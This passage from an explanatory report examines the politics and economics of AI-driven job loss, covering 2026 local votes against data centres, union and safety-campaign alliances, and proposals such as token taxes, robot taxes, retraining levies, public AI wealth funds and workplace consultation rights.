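Economists and political scientists have mostly studied how governments might compensate workers who lose out, but politicians hardly mention compensation. Chueri and Törnberg's count may slightly understate interest in redistribution, because they classify a tax meant to discourage job-replacing technology as a restriction. But politicians probably say little about compensation mainly because large job losses have not happened yet, so there are few people to compensate. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred was about AI and work.

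Radical-left parties were the most likely to describe AI as a threat to workers and to call for restrictions. Green parties also saw a threat but were evenly divided between regulating AI and promoting it. Social democrats spoke about equally of threats and opportunities and leaned towards adoption. Conservatives and liberals were enthusiastic, and so was the radical right, even though it has gained votes from workers exposed to automation. Radical-right parties apparently believe they can win those votes by talking about immigration and national decline, without opposing automation. Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, so some of today's critics may soften if they win power.

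Many American voters don't seem to think either party represents them on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and 31% approved of his handling of the issue.

### The November votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in 10 states held 41 votes on restricting data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data centre development. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures.

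Ohio alone had 21 of the data centre measures. Voters in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned any that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes. In Illinois all seven votes went against the industry, though some were only advisory.

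The 77% is close to national opinion, even though places that hold such votes are likely to have angry residents and good organisers, which should make the result worse for the industry there than elsewhere. In March, Quinnipiac found Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, which is 73% of those with an opinion. In Ohio, where the measures were local, a poll the month before found that 71% of people across the state favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

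Opponents of data centres gave mostly local reasons. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on the power grid. Jamil Davis, an organiser for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Some campaigners see the votes as part of an older fight over pollution in Black neighbourhoods, such as the one around xAI's data centre in Memphis. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists local control and the economic effects of AI.

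In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollsters offered only those reasons, so nobody could choose "AI will take people's jobs", and the poll cannot show how much any of them matters compared with jobs.

A local ban on data centres would do little to protect local jobs from AI. An accountant in Piqua can lose her job to a model running in Virginia, so a ban in Piqua doesn't help her unless enough other towns do the same. A ban does keep a noisy building away and may prevent new demands on the local grid. But the town is more likely to lose out on jobs by refusing a data centre, because it would bring construction work and some permanent posts. Voters who considered these visible jobs mostly saw them as a reason for support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% of those who supported a local data centre gave job creation as a reason.

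Some people may still have voted against a data centre because they dislike AI and had no other chance to vote against it. Researchers could look for such protest votes by comparing neighbourhoods with similar electricity prices and distances from the proposed site. If the ban won a larger share of the vote where more people work in occupations exposed to AI, job fears probably played a part.

Complaints about subsidies come closer to the conflict between workers and shareholders. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and the research group Good Jobs First projects that this will cost the state about $3.3 billion, or roughly $100 for each Texan. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there in November, had called for an end to the exemption. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock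 that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". These voters objected, as taxpayers, to paying for a project whose profits would go to someone else, and workers make a similar complaint when an employer automates.

Data centres were also an issue in larger races. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who made them central to his campaign, won a Senate seat in Ohio. His victory and the Democrats' successes in Texas are weaker evidence of public opinion on data centres than the local measures, because people vote for a candidate for many reasons.

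### Alliances between unions, populists and AI safety campaigners

AI safety campaigners worry mainly that developers will lose control of very capable AI, which could lead to human extinction. They have sometimes found allies among people with other grievances. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill had no provisions specifically for actors, and the governor vetoed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signatories included leading AI researchers, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the Democrat Susan Rice. The statement's preamble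 lists people's "economic obsolescence" as a concern alongside extinction.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. Chueri and Törnberg report that a few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. A national moratorium could satisfy several groups at once, because it would slow the growth of the computing power that developers need, delay the replacement of workers, and spare people near the proposed sites from new construction.

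Some critics oppose the alliance, arguing that talk of extinction diverts attention from more immediate harms such as job losses and misinformation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared the debates about extinction and jobs using interviews from a popular technology podcast. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions and reasoning, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The paired conclusions contradicted each other 82% of the time on extinction and loss of control, but only 37% of the time on jobs. An optimist who says AI will create new occupations and a pessimist who says many people will suffer first can both be right, so there may be more room for agreement on jobs.

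In both debates, guests disagreed more about what would happen and why than about what was desirable. But most of the podcast's guests are experts and executives. A study that included union officials might find more conflict over values, especially over who should bear the losses from a transition that benefits people on average.

The allies would also disagree over what counts as success. An AI system that did everyone's job and never disobeyed an instruction would meet the safety campaigners' main demand but realise the unions' worst fear. A company could also train a dangerous model without replacing anyone. Unions also have different interests from one another, because construction workers build the data centres that office workers might want to stop. Voters in both parties agree on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but left and right would split over other parts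 of the programme. The AP-NORC poll found that Republicans gave more weight to growth and to competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

### Job fears as a reason to slow AI

There is a good case for basing a campaign to slow AI on fear of job losses. About 7 in 10 Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and protecting workers has similar support in both parties. Losing a job is also easier to imagine than losing control of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Support could grow quickly if layoffs spread, because people who now feel safe would start to worry about their own jobs. Rules requiring employers to negotiate before replacing staff with AI would also reduce AI companies' sales, leaving them less money to develop stronger models.

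The argument against campaigning on job losses from AI is that most of the fear is about other people's jobs and may not be strong enough to change how anyone votes. Such a campaign also depends on forecasts. Unemployment is still low, and if AI raises employment or only reduces hiring, a campaign that predicted mass layoffs will look foolish, even if the technology is dangerous for other reasons. If the layoffs do come, companies will already have built the capable systems that safety campaigners wanted to prevent.

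Workers' fears can also be eased without slowing automation. The West Coast longshoremen asked for more machines once they had a guaranteed income, and Hollywood's actors agreed to digital copies in return for consent and pay. Such deals serve a union's members but leave them with less reason to support a moratorium on AI development. Fear for jobs therefore seems a better basis for rules on how employers use AI than for a moratorium, which would need supporters who would not drop their opposition in exchange for money.

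## Proposals to share the gains from AI

The longshoremen's and actors' contracts each share the gains from machines with the members of one union. In 2026 politicians, researchers and AI companies proposed sharing the gains from AI more widely through taxes on automation, a levy to pay for retraining, public ownership of shares in AI companies, and a legal right to consultation at work. Nearly all of these proposals are still bills or policy papers.

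### Taxing automation

In an October 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the money going to workers displaced by AI. Republican senator Lindsey Graham thought such a bill would be "dead on arrival", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI*.

House Democrats Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced a more detailed bill in late summer 2026, which Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

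A company that sells all its tokens at full price would pay the 3%. The tax on tokens matters only if a company gives away so much AI, or uses so much itself, that its tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its revenue.

If AI companies had $200 billion of taxable revenue, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 80,000 jobs at $75,000 each. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all at that rate would cost about $128 billion, or 64% of the companies' revenue. The tax looks more adequate if AI has caused the unemployment, because AI companies would then presumably have much more revenue. If they had $2 trillion, a 6.4% tax would be enough.

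AI companies would probably pass some of the tax on to their customers, which would make automation more expensive. But 3% is too little to change many decisions. An employer who can replace a $60,000 job with $20,000 of AI would pay at most about $600 more. The rate would also be the same for every use of AI, whether hospital nurses use it to write up their notes or a call centre uses it to replace staff.

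*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, argues that tax officials can audit them and that they pose little risk to innovation. A tax on robots is harder to design, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites doubts that governments could define, administer or justify one. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation.

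Some people and companies in the technology industry have suggested taxing AI or automation. Bill Gates wants a tax on tokens and robots because he thinks the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and admits this would be against his own financial interest. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 mentions "taxes related to automated labor" among several ways to rely more on taxing capital, Fortune reported. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI told Osmonbekov whether it supports the House bill, which expires if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

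### The rate that economists would set

Economists usually advise against taxing machines. A theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that a government should tax people's income and spending but leave firms free to produce as cheaply as they can. However, the theorem assumes that the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) models an economy in which robots can replace routine workers but make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes, not which type of worker they are. If it pays generous benefits to everyone who earns $30,000, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn $30,000 and collect the benefits too. This limits how generous the government can be. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay between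 the two groups, so the engineer gains less from cutting her hours, and the government can do more for routine workers.

The best tax on robots in this model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero, because the older routine workers, who cannot change occupation, have retired by then. The model assumes that younger people choose their occupation before they start work, and the government wants them to choose non-routine jobs.

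Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reach similar rates with a different method. They use evidence on how robots change wages at different income levels, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, to calculate the tax that best balances lower inequality against lost output. They do this without modelling how firms produce things. The tax comes to between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* Werning says that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off", partly because governments have other ways to redistribute income.

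The Hyundai robots show why a small tax can be worthwhile when a large one is not. Hyundai could pay up to 263 million won for a robot that does one worker's job for five years and still break even. With a tax of 5.1%, the highest price it could pay before tax is

263 ÷ 1.051 ≈ 250 million won.

The tax therefore stops Hyundai from buying a robot only if the robot costs between 250 and 263 million won. Robots at those prices would have saved the company very little, so blocking them protects jobs at almost no cost. A tax of 100% would also stop Hyundai from buying a robot at 132 million won, which would have saved it 131 million. It would be better to let Hyundai buy that robot and tax the profits, as long as the government actually taxes them.

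A small robot tax raises little money for compensation. On a robot that costs 250 million won, it brings in a single payment of 12.75 million won, a little over two months' pay for the worker the robot replaces. In both studies, most of the redistribution has to come through income tax. Rebelo and colleagues (2022) also consider adding a fixed payment for everyone to the present tax system, and find that a robot tax is then worthwhile as long as robots do only some of the routine work.

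Critics often object that a robot tax would slow productivity growth. Senator Ron Johnson notes that a high percentage of Americans once worked on farms, and says the decline in their number was a good thing. The objection is strong against a high tax, but much weaker against a rate of 1 to 5%, which mostly discourages "so-so" automation, the kind that replaces workers but raises productivity little. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning find that technological progress is always welcome, and that the best tax may fall as automation deepens, even if inequality keeps rising.

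The rates may not suit AI, because both studies are about technology that mainly replaced routine workers. If AI instead replaces well-paid office workers, it could narrow the pay gap between them and manual workers, and reducing inequality would no longer be a reason for a tax. But *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, presumably because the tax supports their pay and keeps them in office jobs, where they produce more.

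*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also describes an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that laid-off workers spend less at other companies, an effect each employer ignores when it decides on layoffs. A tax could make employers take this into account, but lower interest rates or higher public spending could restore demand without slowing automation.

### A levy for retraining and support

In *Strike while AI is hot*, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, proposes a "worker support levy" to finance a shared fund for training, representation and legal help. Each worker could spend money from the fund through a digital "portable benefits wallet", for example on union membership or a course from an approved organisation. The benefits would follow workers from job to job, which would help people who have no settled workplace in which to bargain.

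IPPR's summary of the plan does not give a rate or say how employers and workers would split the cost. Enrolment would be automatic, as it is for British workplace pensions, to which both contribute. A levy of 0.5% of pay would put £175 a year in the wallet of a worker earning £35,000, enough for a short course. But money in individual wallets would not be available to the people who need it most. If the fund instead kept all the money for people who lose their jobs to AI, and one worker in a hundred did so each year, each of them could receive £17,500, or half a year's pay. This would insure workers against losing their occupation, which private companies do not do.

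A levy on pay makes employing people slightly more expensive, which encourages employers to automate. A levy on profits or AI spending would avoid this problem, but companies could shift profits abroad or disguise their AI spending.

In May 2026 Paul Nowak, general secretary of Britain's union federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), said that workers should help design, govern and negotiate AI, according to IPPR's *Overhaul worker rights to prevent AI-driven inequality* (2026). His statement did not mention the levy, which is so far only a recommendation to ministers.

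In the United States, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler have proposed that taxpayers share the cost of retraining. Their bill would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on teaching workers about AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit is attractive to companies, but they would still have little reason to train people they plan to dismiss, and many would have trained the others without it.

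### Public funds that own shares

Since few workers own many shares, a government could own shares on everyone's behalf and pay out the dividends. In June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to do this, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The cost would therefore fall on existing shareholders, including pension funds that have invested in chipmakers.

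Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for every American, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If only the country's roughly 270 million adults received the money, each would get

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 270 million ≈ $1,300.

That is about 2% of a wage of $60,000. The table compares this with smaller funds and a lower payout.

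| Fund | Value of shares | Yearly payout | Payment per adult | Share of a $60,000 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,300 | 2.2% |
| The same, with a lower payout | $7 trillion | 1% | $260 | 0.4% |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | 5% | $130 | 0.2% |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | 5% | $8 | 0.01% |

Even a very large fund can pay only a small dividend if it pays everyone. If the same $350 billion went only to people who had lost their jobs, it could fully replace wages of $60,000 for about 5.8 million of them, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

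The 5% payout is optimistic. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and that the fund could not sell its shares (Mollenkamp 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). He acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Even a profitable company worth 25 times its yearly profit earns only 4% of its value each year, so it could not pay out 5% for long.

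The $7 trillion figure is also based on the assumption that the tax would not lower share prices. Under the bill, a seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and appoint directors. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety and other goals, even if this hurt the company financially. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop developments that would destroy jobs, but investors would presumably pay less for shares in a company where the public had that power. The more often the commission used it to protect jobs, the smaller the dividends would probably be.

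In its April paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in both AI companies and the wider group of firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Including the wider group makes sense because much of the profit from replacing a worker goes to the employer rather than the software's seller. Sanders's fund would own half of OpenAI but no share of a bank or insurer that cut its staff.

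The paper did not specify who would pay. By the summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that every leading American AI developer contribute 5% of its shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. None of the other developers had agreed, the talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

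Some form of public ownership has support on both the left and the right. President Trump has said that "pieces could be given to the American public". *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours a national fund, whereas his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put shares in "Trump Accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public ownership but not with a 50% stake. In Britain, IPPR's *Government risks ‘techlash’ unless it shows who benefits from AI* (2026) called for a national AI fund.

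Sanders's own bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. It went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026). Mollenkamp thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Analysts told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they cannot stop investors from financing foreign companies instead.

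Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be offering the public a small stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owns 5% of a company loses money when it regulates the company strictly or lets it fail, and voters who receive a yearly dividend may not want either to happen.

### A legal right to consultation

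IPPR also wants the law to require employers to tell their workers what AI they use, and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing more. It also wants new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards. These measures would take up employers' time and reduce their flexibility. The TUC likewise wants stronger bargaining rights over new technology.

Some countries already require employers to consult workers. British employers who plan to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days must consult them, but by then the company may already have bought the software. German employers must inform and consult their works council, an elected body of employees, when they plan to introduce AI.

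A duty to consult would give other workers roughly what Hyundai's union obtained in 2026, a voice but no veto. It helps workers most when they can act on a disagreement, for example by striking or outvoting management on a board. A duty to negotiate is stronger, but unless someone can break a deadlock, the employer can negotiate for a while and then go ahead.

Consulting workers need not be expensive. If new software will save a company £1 million a year for five years, a three-month delay for consultation costs it about £250,000, or 5% of the total. Consultation might also lead to better software. Half of the workers IPPR surveyed said they had no say in decisions about AI at work, and one in five said AI was making their job worse. An employer could address some of their complaints, such as those about surveillance and heavier workloads, without giving up automation. Consultation does not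 help people whom the company would have hired but no longer needs.

American proposals are more limited. Jacobs has co-sponsored a bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, and four senators from both parties want better official statistics on these layoffs. Neither would give workers a say before they lost their jobs. The No Robot Bosses Act would ban employers from using automated decision systems in certain ways and is in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026).

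### The case for existing taxes and benefits

Governments already tax the gains from automation. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) points out that firms with robots still pay tax on their profits, sales and remaining workers' wages. Rebelo and colleagues reject Gates's argument that a robot tax must replace lost income tax, because in their model automation raises total tax revenue.

Whether this happens depends on how much output grows and how heavily a country taxes capital. In the worked example from the beginning, output per worker was 100, wages were 60 and capital income was 40. If the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, it collects 24. If automation raises output to 110 and workers and owners split it equally, revenue rises to 24.75. If output rises only to 101, with the same equal split, revenue falls to 22.7. Taxing capital income at the same rate as wages would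 solve this problem and would not require a definition of a robot.

With ordinary benefits, officials also don't have to decide whether AI caused a layoff. Employers have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI or to conceal it, and a special benefit would give workers a reason to exaggerate it too. A cashier whose shop closed because of high rents needs help just as much as one who lost her job to a self-service checkout. If unemployment benefit is too low or ends too soon, a government can raise or extend it for both.

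Automation can also help people who own no shares, by making goods cheaper and creating new jobs. Mechanised cotton made cloth affordable for millions, and the descendants of Johnson's farmers found other work. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised Sanders's forecast of nearly 100 million lost jobs, pointing out that Sanders's staff had used ChatGPT to model the losses. If far fewer jobs are lost, a special tax may slow useful technology to solve a problem that existing programmes could have handled.

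These are good arguments against schemes that depend on identifying victims of AI, but weaker arguments for changing nothing. Cheaper goods and new jobs arrived too late for most handloom weavers. The American tax system may also encourage automation. An employer who pays a worker $60,000 owes another $4,590 in payroll tax, so a machine that does the job for $63,000 is cheaper, even though it costs more than the worker's wage. Cutting payroll tax would remove that incentive, but the government would need to find the money elsewhere.

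Amodei thinks fast growth should provide the money for shared prosperity. But if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects a significant part of the workforce to need long-term income support, which governments could finance by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax.

### Why a promise of compensation may not end opposition

If a new technology raises total income, the winners can in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained why workers may still oppose the technology, even if most of them would gain.

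In a town of 100 voters, 40 know that a new technology will bring them 10 each. Of the other 60, 15 will also gain 10 and 45 will lose 5, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each of the 60 can therefore expect

(15 × 10 − 45 × 5) ÷ 60 = −1.25.

They defeat the technology by 60 votes to 40, although 55 people would have gained and the town as a whole would have been 325 better off. If everyone had known in advance whether they would gain, it would have won by 55 to 45. It would also survive a vote held after it arrived, because by then the 15 opponents who gained would know it.

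Companies usually install AI without a vote. By the time the public can vote on it, the people who benefit may know who they are and have less reason to compensate those who lose. It therefore makes sense for workers to demand compensation early, as the West Coast longshoremen did in 1960.

In the example, fully compensating the 45 losers would cost 225. If the 40 certain winners paid, they would give up 5.6 each and keep 4.4. The 60 would then have nothing to lose and should vote in favour if they believed the promise. If they care only about the average result, they need to see at least a one-in-three chance of getting the money. But people who might lose their homes care about more than the average. If a loss matters twice as much to them as an equal gain, they need to see at least a two-in-three chance.

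They have good reason to doubt it. If all 55 winners share the cost, they outnumber the losers and can vote to end the payments once the technology is in place. If only the 40 pay, they need support from some of the other 15 to end the payments. Payments funded by taxing a few rich companies are therefore harder to vote away, since the companies have few votes, but those companies can spend heavily on election campaigns. Sanders warns that AI companies have enough money to defeat any candidate who talks about sensible regulation.

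Sanders's bill would not guarantee the dividend either. It authorises payments of up to 5% of the fund's value, less costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law providing for them. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund for decades, so such a scheme can last. But the amount fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, and a worker would find it hard to plan her retirement around a payment that varies so much.

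Giving people shares in their own names would make the promise harder to break, because a government would have to take away property they already owned. Paying compensation before the machines arrive would be safer still, but nobody would yet know whom to pay.

Companies also have reason to doubt a government's promises. In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, the government plans to end the robot tax and treat future routine workers less generously, so that young people train for other jobs. Once those people have chosen their occupations, the government would do better to tax robots again and help the routine workers. An investor who expects this may put less money into automation even while the tax is low.

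Finally, some losses are hard to compensate with money. Jacobs's survey and the European voting studies suggest that some workers care about their work or their status as well as their pay. Rebelo and colleagues begin their paper with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which people replaced by machines live on government support. They call this world dystopian, even though nobody in it has to starve. The House bill partly addresses this objection because it would spend the tax revenue on jobs rather than payments, but laid-off workers such as programmers may not want jobs building houses.
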